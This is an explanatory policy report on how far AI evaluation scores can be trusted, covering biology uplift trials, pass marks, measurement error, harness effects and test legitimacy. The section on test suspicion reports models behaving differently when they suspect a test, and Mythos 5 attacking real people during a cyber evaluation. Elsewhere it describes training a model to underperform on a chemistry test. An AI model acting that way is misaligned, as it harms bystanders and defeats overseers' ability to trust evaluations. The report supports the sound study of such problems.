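A grader that checks only the final state of the booking records can pass an agent that did nothing. If a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, the records should stay the same, so an agent that never reads the request passes along with one that refuses the refund.

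An idle agent would pass 38 of every 100 tasks. If an agent that scores 50% passed all of those, it completed only 12 of the 62 tasks that required it to do something, or about 19%.

In a safety evaluation, the same flaw could mislead officials in either direction. If the test measures a dangerous ability, undeserved passes make the agent look more dangerous than it is. If it measures good conduct, an agent that is too incompetent to cause harm can appear restrained, and a more capable version may score much lower. Before adopting a test, an agency can easily check for this flaw by running an agent that does nothing.

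## Whether biology test scores predict real danger

Even a test scored without error may be a poor predictor of what happens outside it. Biology is a good field to check this in, because researchers have both tested models with questions and watched novices use those models in a laboratory. So far, the question scores look much more alarming than the laboratory results.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

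The Virology Capabilities Test, which contractors plan to build into the European Commission's assessments, had 322 questions in its original version. According to SecureBio, they cover practical work with viruses, especially experiments that have gone wrong, and many depend on visual knowledge. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, but it chose methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, so the test still covers knowledge that an attacker might need.

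Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model gets the point only if it picks every true statement and no false one. This makes guessing nearly useless, but it also magnifies small differences in accuracy. On a question with seven statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right about 23% of the time. At 91% per statement, the figure is 52%. A model can therefore score more than twice as high as an expert without knowing twice as much.

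Virologists took the same test to provide a human baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. They scored 22.2% on average. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

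"Better than every expert" is weaker than it sounds. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague, but the rules forbade this. SecureBio's experts also often answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores are imprecise. But the gap between 22% and 52% is too large for these details to explain.

Models that anyone can download now perform at a similar level. SecureBio revised the test in July 2026 to 279 questions, 107 of which need no images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on those 107 for 13 downloadable models. The best model scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

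### From a good score to a dangerous novice

Suppose an official reads that a model beats every virologist tested, and concludes that it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. That conclusion needs five further claims:

1. The model's advice is as good on an attacker's problems as on the test's questions.
2. A novice can ask for the right advice and notice when it is wrong.
3. The novice can carry out the advice by hand.
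4. The novice would do worse with a search engine and instructional videos.
5. Laboratory skill is the main obstacle, so that someone who overcomes it could also obtain materials, avoid detection and cause harm.

The test directly measures only the model's knowledge. Reflection AI acknowledges that the test does not measure success in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's performance.

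A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that cannot answer practical virology questions is unlikely to rescue a novice's experiment, so developers could once use low scores to help rule out danger. METR (2026) points out that they lost this evidence of safety when models overtook experts on most such tests. That loss does not show that the models are dangerous.

### Novices answering questions

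Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices can get biology knowledge out of AI models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, which is above the virologists' average.

The study reported that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" across eight sets of tasks. A separate group with programming experience completed some of these sets. The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio; accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to a 3.4-fold increase and still very large. Safeguards did little to prevent this, since 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

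On most tests, the best model working alone did better than novices using models, so the novices were ignoring or spoiling good answers. In one long virology exercise, the group with AI did no better than the group without it (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving both groups the key scientific paper removed much of the advantage of having AI, because participants no longer had to find the right source. Missing instructions and refusals by some models make the result less reliable. If the explanation is right, though, measured uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group has to read.

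### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The strongest evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

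Participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in laboratories. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

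| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The trial found no significant difference in the main outcome. The group with AI had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

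The P value for regular attenders is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the result deserves caution. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and analyzing several tasks with two ways of counting participants makes it more likely that some result will be significant by chance. The P values also come from one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily because they test only for improvement.

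Hong and colleagues then looked for partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial.

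The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would probably welcome a finding of no uplift. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance and kept the assessors and statistician from knowing who was in which group, so that interest had little chance of affecting the result.

### What a non-significant result means

The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect, because the confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI users succeeding about a quarter as often as the others or more than two and a half times as often. There were only nine successes in total, so two or three more in either group would have changed the estimate substantially.

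Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling, to about 17%.

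The trial is therefore poor evidence against a modest uplift but reasonably good evidence against a large one. If mid-2025 models had enabled most novices to finish the core tasks, the trial would almost certainly have detected it.

Many specialists had expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main outcome. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%, while people with strong forecasting records predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, which would be a problem for any agency that relies on them alone to interpret test scores.

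### Why the questions and the trial disagree

Question tests may overstate danger. AI raised scores on the Virology Capabilities Test more than fivefold but had no detectable effect on whether participants in the laboratory trial finished the core work. The strongest evidence for this interpretation is that both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the models' age cannot explain the difference. The participants' education cannot explain it either, since those in the laboratory had more scientific training on average than those who took the test.

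Hong and colleagues suggest that questions written by experts already contain much of the expertise. A virologist knows which details matter and uses the correct terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn from video than from text.

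*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had similar trouble. In an early version, ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The final version used a different model and gave a more worrying result. Three of five novices with AI completed the experiment at the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. With ten people, that difference could easily be due to chance, and experts helped participants who were stuck.

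Laboratory trials may instead understate danger, because people need time to learn to use a model well and companies release new models before the results appear. Four leading models came out while Active Site was running its trial. Participants had received only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped, though better training could have.

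The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, because it supplied a working laboratory and the materials and divided the work into separate tasks. An attacker might have much longer than eight weeks, but would have to arrange all of this without attracting attention.

The first reading has better support for novices using mid-2025 models, but that conclusion should not be extended to the models of late 2026 or to people who already have laboratory skills. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio thought that the model's tendency to withhold practical details probably limited its value to novices, but that its broader advice might help experienced researchers. METR argues that trials with expert teams are needed but will be much harder to run, partly because success at new research is difficult to define.

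### Later trials ask for plans

Laboratory evidence has lagged behind the models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and cited the Active Site trial. In two other trials reported in 2026, participants wrote plans that nobody carried out.

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the larger one to assess a model before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which had 527 non-expert participants, about 140 of them for biology. Some planned a hypothetical attack with the model, some with only the internet, and some began without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

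The study found no "material uplift" in biology, which it defined as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans, so a smaller benefit would not have counted. Experts nevertheless rated the instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans made with AI. Good instruction evidently need not produce a materially better plan, which is another reason not to infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers.

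Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial before releasing its Beam model. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another downloadable model. Both models score above 50% on the text-only virology questions, but 17 of the 20 plans scored zero.

The trial compared two models and had no group working without AI, so it cannot support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. One participant earned about 85% of all the points in the Kimi K3 group.

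### What would connect a score to uplift

A single trial with models of roughly equal ability cannot show whether uplift rises with test scores. To test that, researchers would have to assign models with clearly different scores to similar groups of novices. Suppose models that score 20%, 40% and 60% on the virology questions raised novices' success in the laboratory by 0, 5 and 15 percentage points. An agency could then treat a high score as a warning. If all three models helped novices equally, the score would be useless as a warning, however accurately it measured knowledge.

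By a standard calculation, such a trial would need about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 7% to 14%. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured progress and not only final success. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that each person can attempt even after failing the previous one. Researchers could also have participants answer test questions with a model before the laboratory work, to see whether those who score well do better at it. Including people with more training in using AI would help distinguish the model's limits from the user's.

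Even if test scores reliably predicted laboratory success, researchers would still need to establish how much that success raises the risk of actual harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Under that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters expected a fivefold difference in novices' success rates to roughly double the risk. These estimates are informed judgements, and there are no outbreak data to check them against.

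METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check the cheaper question tests that developers run for each release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. The proposal assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. That assumption fails for downloadable models because a developer cannot recall the copies, so a trial of such a model would have to finish before release.

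## Pass marks and what happens once a test counts

Even an agency that knew exactly how test scores relate to danger would have to choose the score at which it acts, called the pass mark. A model must reach the pass mark in a test of good conduct but stay below it in a test of a dangerous ability. China publishes the pass rates in its standard, while the US government classifies its threshold for cyber capability. Most other official tests have no pass mark.

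### False alarms and missed dangers

Wherever officials set the pass mark, they will sometimes restrict a harmless model (a false alarm) and sometimes leave a dangerous one alone (a missed danger). Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous and an agency can choose among three marks. The last three columns add up the errors, counting each error of the less serious kind as 1.

| Agency acts at | Dangers missed | False alarms | Cost if both errors are equally bad | Cost if a miss is ten times as bad | Cost if a false alarm is twice as bad |
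|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 40 | 41 | 50 | 81 |
| 70% | 5 | 8 | 13 | 58 | 21 |
| 80% | 15 | 1 | 16 | 151 | 17 |

Each pass mark is the best choice in one of the three columns. Choosing a column means deciding how many useful products the public should give up to avoid one dangerous one, and no one can work that out from the error counts.

The same trade-off applies to a single model. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, acting is the better choice when

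p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Two officials can agree about all the evidence and still reach opposite decisions because they weigh errors differently. An official who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability of danger reaches 1%, while one who thinks they are equally bad should wait until it passes 50%.

Companies make this choice too. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable's cyber filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

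Some thresholds are not numerical. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. The company judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 after an exercise in which graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. If nobody states a threshold in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it moved after the results came in. Anthropic could reply that several imperfect measures support a better judgement than one figure, and that a published figure is easier to game.

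### How exam boards set a mark

Exam boards have long experience with this problem. One of their best-known methods is named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the average of these scores across judges becomes the pass mark. Many panels also discuss their disagreements, look at how real candidates did, and estimate again.

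The health ministry with the medicines helpline could have used this method instead of choosing 90 because it looked sensible. Five pharmacists would describe an adviser who is only just good enough to answer parents unsupervised. They would then estimate that adviser's chance of answering each question correctly, perhaps 98% for the paracetamol question and 60% for one about a rare interaction between two drugs. If their totals for the 100 questions came to 84, 88, 90, 91 and 97, the average would be 90, so the pass mark would be the same and the chatbot that scored 87 would still fail. But the totals vary enough that the average has a standard error of about 2 points, so another five equally qualified pharmacists could easily have set the mark at 88 or 92.

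The method leaves a record that a company that fails the test can challenge question by question. Deciding what "only just good enough" means is still a value judgement.

Angoff's method is much harder to apply to dangerous abilities. The borderline candidate would be a model that can only just help a novice produce a virus, and no judge has seen one. Specialists may also misjudge what novices can do, as the virologists who forecast the result of Active Site's trial did. A borderline human usually gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, but a model may do the reverse, so the same total score can reflect different abilities.

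### Margins of error near the mark

DualChem, the benchmark with secret questions that Scale AI wrote for the American testing centre, has 600 questions, and the best model answered about 67% of them. Let us invent a rule that the government restricts any model that reaches 70%. If the questions are an independent random sample of all the questions Scale could have asked, the standard error of the score is

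√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) = 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 63% to 71%. The interval includes the pass mark, so the agency can't be confident that the model is below the mark.

The agency therefore needs a rule for cases of doubt. If it acts only when the whole interval is above 70%, a model has to score about 74% before the agency steps in. If it clears a model only when the whole interval is below 70%, the model has to score about 66% or less. The first rule favours the developer and the second favours the public, so choosing between them is another value judgement, even after everyone has agreed on the mark. A longer test would narrow the range of doubtful scores, but slowly. Separating a score of 67% from a mark of 70% takes about 950 questions.

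Real questions are rarely independent. If they come in groups of ten, with each group about one molecule, a model that gets one question right is more likely to get the others in that group right. With a modest correlation of 0.2 within each group, the 600 questions provide about as much information as 214 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 61–73%.

Graders add further error. Caban proposes minimum levels of agreement between graders that rise with the consequences of the score: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 where a score determines deployment or legal compliance. (Perfect agreement is 1, and agreement no better than chance is 0.) The exact figures are debatable, but it is right to require more agreement when more depends on the score. Current practice falls far short of this. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents in Caban's survey, 26 reported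 no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The 95% interval applies only to the conditions under which the test was run. Changing those conditions can move a score much more than sampling error does, as happened in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games.

A model plays these games through a harness, software that connects it to the task and controls what it can see and remember. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this harness, in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system.

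The 37-point gap is about ten times the margin of error in the DualChem example. It is more accurate to treat either score as a measurement of the model and its harness together, because a harness can't solve puzzles by itself. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) instead attributes the score to the harness alone.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes letting the model retain its earlier reasoning and turning on compaction, which condenses a long record so that the model can continue working. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

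OpenAI looked for those settings because the low score puzzled it. A company has much less reason to look for settings that make its model better at designing weapons, so officials should be more suspicious of a low score on a dangerous task than of one on a puzzle.

Tests for a dangerous ability should use the best setup that a capable attacker could build, which is why the EU's Code of Practice requires testers to match such attackers. A ministry buying a chatbot should test it with the tools and budget its staff will use. In either case, a pass mark of 70% is meaningless until someone specifies the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. GPT-6 Astra would have scored above or below 70% in the same month, depending on the setup.

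Scores on tests of conversation also vary with the choice of "user," which is often a second AI model. Caban describes research in which replacing one simulated user with another changed agents' success rates on online shopping tasks by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. They also measured less accurately how well agents served speakers of African American and Indian English, so a single pass mark could hide worse service for those groups.

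### What happens to a test that developers need to pass

Once a score has consequences, developers have a reason to change it, and some ways of doing so leave the underlying ability untouched.

The crudest way to inflate a score is to train a model on the test questions. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a subject without having seen them, but has memorised leaked answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 100% on the leaked part and 60% on the rest, or 68% overall. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where old test questions often end up.

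A developer can also optimise for a test without seeing its questions, by training on similar ones or learning which answers the grader scores highly. If the test represents the domain well, this may improve the product. It is harmful when it changes the model's behaviour only on the test. For example, a company that wants a *low* score on a chemistry test could train its model to refuse questions phrased in the test's style, while the model still answers a poisoner who phrases the request differently.

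Tests also wear out when models get better, even if everyone is honest. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model in which the value of a question for comparing models is

closeness of its difficulty to the best models' ability × (1 − exposure)

Exposure runs from 0, for a question that nobody could have prepared for, to 1, for one that has become entirely predictable. A question has almost no value if every model answers it correctly or every model gets it wrong. The benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of its questions' values, and random error in its scores is inversely proportional to that sum, so halving the validity doubles the error.

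In a saturated test of 600 questions, two leading models might both answer the same 500 correctly, while one gets 50 of the other 100 right and the other gets 60. Their total scores would be 91.7% and 93.3%. The comparison rests on only 100 questions, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference, but an official might take the scores for precise results from a long test. Tests can saturate quickly. Models scored above the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers designed to be hard, within 18 months of its introduction.

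Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacement questions to rise steeply, because fewer people can write them. They also expect private suppliers to invest too little, since a good test benefits many people who never pay for it. Their evidence on the cost of experts comes from micro1, whose platform covers more than a thousand credentialed professionals. A business like that gains if governments decide they need more expert questions, but the underinvestment argument does not depend on its data.

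In their model, a good benchmark separates the leading systems from each other. An agency with a pass mark needs questions whose difficulty is close to the mark, because it has to know whether a system is above or below it and may not care which system is best. A saturated test can still show this for weaker systems. It stops being useful when every new system exceeds the mark, since the result is then known before anyone runs the test.

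### When a model suspects a test

Many tests of how an AI model tends to behave depend on the model not knowing that it is being tested, and this condition is failing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's testing of models before release. In one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the same figure.

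This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Suppose an agency thinks a model is equally likely to be consistent or opportunistic. A consistent model behaves well 99% of the time in all conditions. An opportunistic model behaves well 99% of the time when it suspects a test, but only 30% of the time otherwise. If opportunistic models suspect a test in 10% of tests, seeing the model behave well in one test raises the probability that it is consistent from 50% to 73%. If they suspect one in 96% of tests, the probability rises to only 51%.

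The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 is opportunistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Invariance matters more to an official. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic reported little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

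Looking only at the 4% of cases with no stated suspicion wouldn't settle the matter, because those cases are few and a model can detect that it is being tested without writing it down.

Evaluation awareness makes a clean result much less reassuring, but it gives officials little reason to dismiss bad behaviour. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cyber evaluation, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks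 it is in a simulation.

Tests of ability are less affected by a model's awareness that it is being tested. A model that correctly answers half the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test has the knowledge to do so, whether or not it detects the test. Its awareness affects the score only if it deliberately does badly.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that imitates the environments in which people use models. It would also help to run each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and publish the difference. A large difference would show that the ordinary score can't be trusted, though a small one would not prove that the model is consistent, because it might have recognised both versions as tests.

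### NIST's held-out tests

Evaluators usually keep test questions secret to prevent models from being trained on them. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that runs held-out tests as a neutral third party. Its first three tasks all combine images with text. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tasks, and its *AITE Test Results* gives scores for a single example model. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

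| Subject | What the model must do | Trials | Example model's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | Estimate from an image of a measurement whether it shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome | Decide from an image whether a list of genetic variants is right | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
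| Public safety | Decide from three video frames whether an emergency or similar event is taking place | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

Under the road map in NIST (2026), an outside group supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in the order they arrive, then publishes each model's name, score and margin of error. The people who write a test therefore don't run it or announce the results, whereas Scale did all three for DualChem. NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

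The scoring rules also include value judgements. The genome test gives false alarms and misses equal weight. Random guessing would score 0.50 on that measure, so the example model did slightly worse than chance. The public safety test weights the two errors differently, presumably because missing a fire and sending a crew to a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Changing the weights could change which of two models ranks higher, even before a pass mark is discussed.

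AITE is still small. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period was due to begin in August 2026, and the programme will accept only a few more tests and models in its first phase. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks eventually. None of the first three tasks concerns a dangerous ability. Participation is voluntary, and there is no pass mark.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also warns that results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and that a score is not an endorsement. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from seeing them in advance, but it does not make three video frames a good test of emergency monitoring or stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

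### Checking questions that outsiders can't see

Keeping test questions secret protects the meaning of a score but stops outsiders from finding faults that would undermine it. A chemist who could read DualChem might notice that 40 of its answers are wrong. Esposito and Zhang point out that publishing a test's questions uses up the test, while publishing its methods makes it more trustworthy. They recommend a protected pool of questions, open procedures and independent governance.

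An agency that keeps its questions secret can still give outsiders something to check in four ways:

| Method | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish sample questions | Style, difficulty and scoring | The owner may choose the best ones |
| Publish retired questions | The real test, after the event | Too late for anyone whom an error has already harmed |
| Let an independent expert inspect the live test | Any current question and its answer | Everyone else has to trust the expert |
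| Rotate the questions | Nothing directly, but each leak does less damage | New sets may be easier or harder |

Sample questions are easy to provide and help a developer understand what a test involves, but they are weak evidence of its quality. If an inspector picks 60 questions at random and finds no faults, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the test's questions are faulty. The inspector can't conclude this if the test's owner chooses the 60 questions.

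Retired questions let everyone check the test, provided they are the ones the agency used. The agency can prove this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the question file before testing. A hash is a short code that is computed from the file but reveals nothing useful about its contents. When the agency releases the questions, outsiders can recompute the hash and see whether the file has changed.

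Rotating question sets works well with retiring them, because the agency can publish each old set when a new one replaces it. But if the new set is 3 points harder, a model could fall below a pass mark without having changed. Exam boards handle this by including some of the same questions in both sets. If earlier models also score 3 points lower on the new set, the agency can lower the mark. The repeated questions stay in use longest, however, so they are the most likely to leak.

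For an ordinary subject such as medicines advice, an agency could combine all four methods at moderate cost. It has fewer options for tests about weapons, because a question about making a nerve agent remains dangerous even after the agency stops using it. The agency can rotate such questions to limit leaks, but it can never release them. Any samples harmless enough to publish would leave out the part of the test that most needs checking. Independent inspection is then the only real check on the questions, and its value depends on finding an inspector who knows the subject and has no stake in the test.

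## When a government may rely on a test written by others

A government might not be entitled to rely on a test even if the test's questions are sound. That depends on legitimacy, which is the standing of a body or procedure to make decisions that others have reason to accept even when they disagree.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, explain legitimacy through "content-independent" reasons, which are reasons to follow a rule whatever one thinks of that particular rule. Members of a club have such a reason if they agreed to follow its rules. Likewise, a developer that fails a legitimate regulator's test has a reason to accept the result even if it considers some of the questions foolish. Technical quality gives a different kind of reason. A developer that accepts results only for that reason will reject any from a test it thinks is inaccurate,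 and developers often think this about tests they fail.

Legal authority isn't enough either. If a statute lets a minister adopt any test, the minister can legally adopt a bad one on a friend's advice. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international institution is legitimate just because states lawfully consented to it, partly because many of those states violate their own citizens' rights. Georgetown Law (2026) blames the legitimacy problems of US federal agencies largely on court-centred thinking, and calls for transparency, care and respect, and oversight as well.

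Public trust depends on what people believe about a test, and they can be wrong. They may trust a careless test because a famous university's name is on it, or dislike a careful one because it fails a popular product. Trust still matters, because developers can leave a voluntary programme they consider unfair.

### Participation, results and procedure

In 1999, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens taking part in politics and governments responding to them, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput", the quality of the process between the two.

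Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge the quality of a governing process by whether policymakers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open. A bad process can discredit both citizens' participation and the results, but a good one can't make up for bad results or for shutting citizens out. By contrast, scholars often assume that participation (input) and results (output) can offset each other, so that good results make up for low participation.

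Small expert groups mostly have to justify their tests by results, because few citizens took part in their work. This is reasonable for some tests. A ministry that buys chatbots based on their test scores can count the chatbots' errors within months and see whether the test worked. But nobody can do this for a test of whether models help people make biological weapons. Ten years without an attack could mean that the test was good, that safeguards elsewhere worked, or that nobody tried. The argument from results is therefore weakest for the most serious risks, where governments depend most on outside experts.

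Schmidt and Wood consider procedure indispensable when results are unclear in the short term, which is a good reason for officials to take extra care over how they choose and use a weapons test. But by Schmidt and Wood's account, procedure can't fully make up for the lack of clear results. Such a test will therefore have a weaker claim to legitimacy than one with visible results, and officials should rely less on its score alone.

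The qualities of a good procedure can also conflict. Schmidt and Wood warn that too many participants of one kind, such as businesses, can harm a formally open process. AILuminate's working group was formally open.

### Institutions that nobody elected

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people who never voted for them. They thought it unrealistic to demand a world election first, and proposed a standard with several parts. It was not designed for groups that write tests, but it adapts to them fairly well:

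| Requirement | For a global institution | For a group whose test governments use |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Democratic states continue to support it | Elected governments review the test and can drop it |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persist in violating basic human rights | The test does not reward violations, such as unlawful discrimination |
| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative is much better | Officials could not easily get a much better test |
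| Integrity | It follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals | The group keeps its promises about secrecy and conflicts of interest |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get information and dispute how it answers for its conduct | Outsiders can dispute who checks the group and by what standard |

Buchanan and Keohane treat the moral, benefit and integrity requirements as considerations that count together toward legitimacy, so an institution can fall short on one and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. This supports using a weak test temporarily when the danger is severe.

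The last requirement rules out the common defence that a contractor is accountable because it reports to the agency that pays it. Accountability to the wrong people can make the fault that critics object to harder to correct. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which was highly accountable to its largest donors but much less so to the people its rules affected.

### Four conditions for a fair decision

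These theories give officials little guidance on particular decisions. A more practical approach comes from health care, where authorities must decide which treatments to fund. Daniels (2000) recounts in *Accountability for reasonableness* that some countries set up national commissions to agree on principles, but the principles were too general to settle actual disputes. Reasonable people differ widely on how much priority to give the sickest patients. Daniels concluded that they could more easily agree on a fair process.

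Daniels and Sabin's (2008) update of *Accountability for reasonableness* gives four conditions. Decision-makers must make their reasons public, rely on reasons that stakeholders can agree are relevant, and revise decisions in light of new evidence and arguments. The fourth is that someone must enforce the other three. The approach influenced how NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, handles social value judgements.

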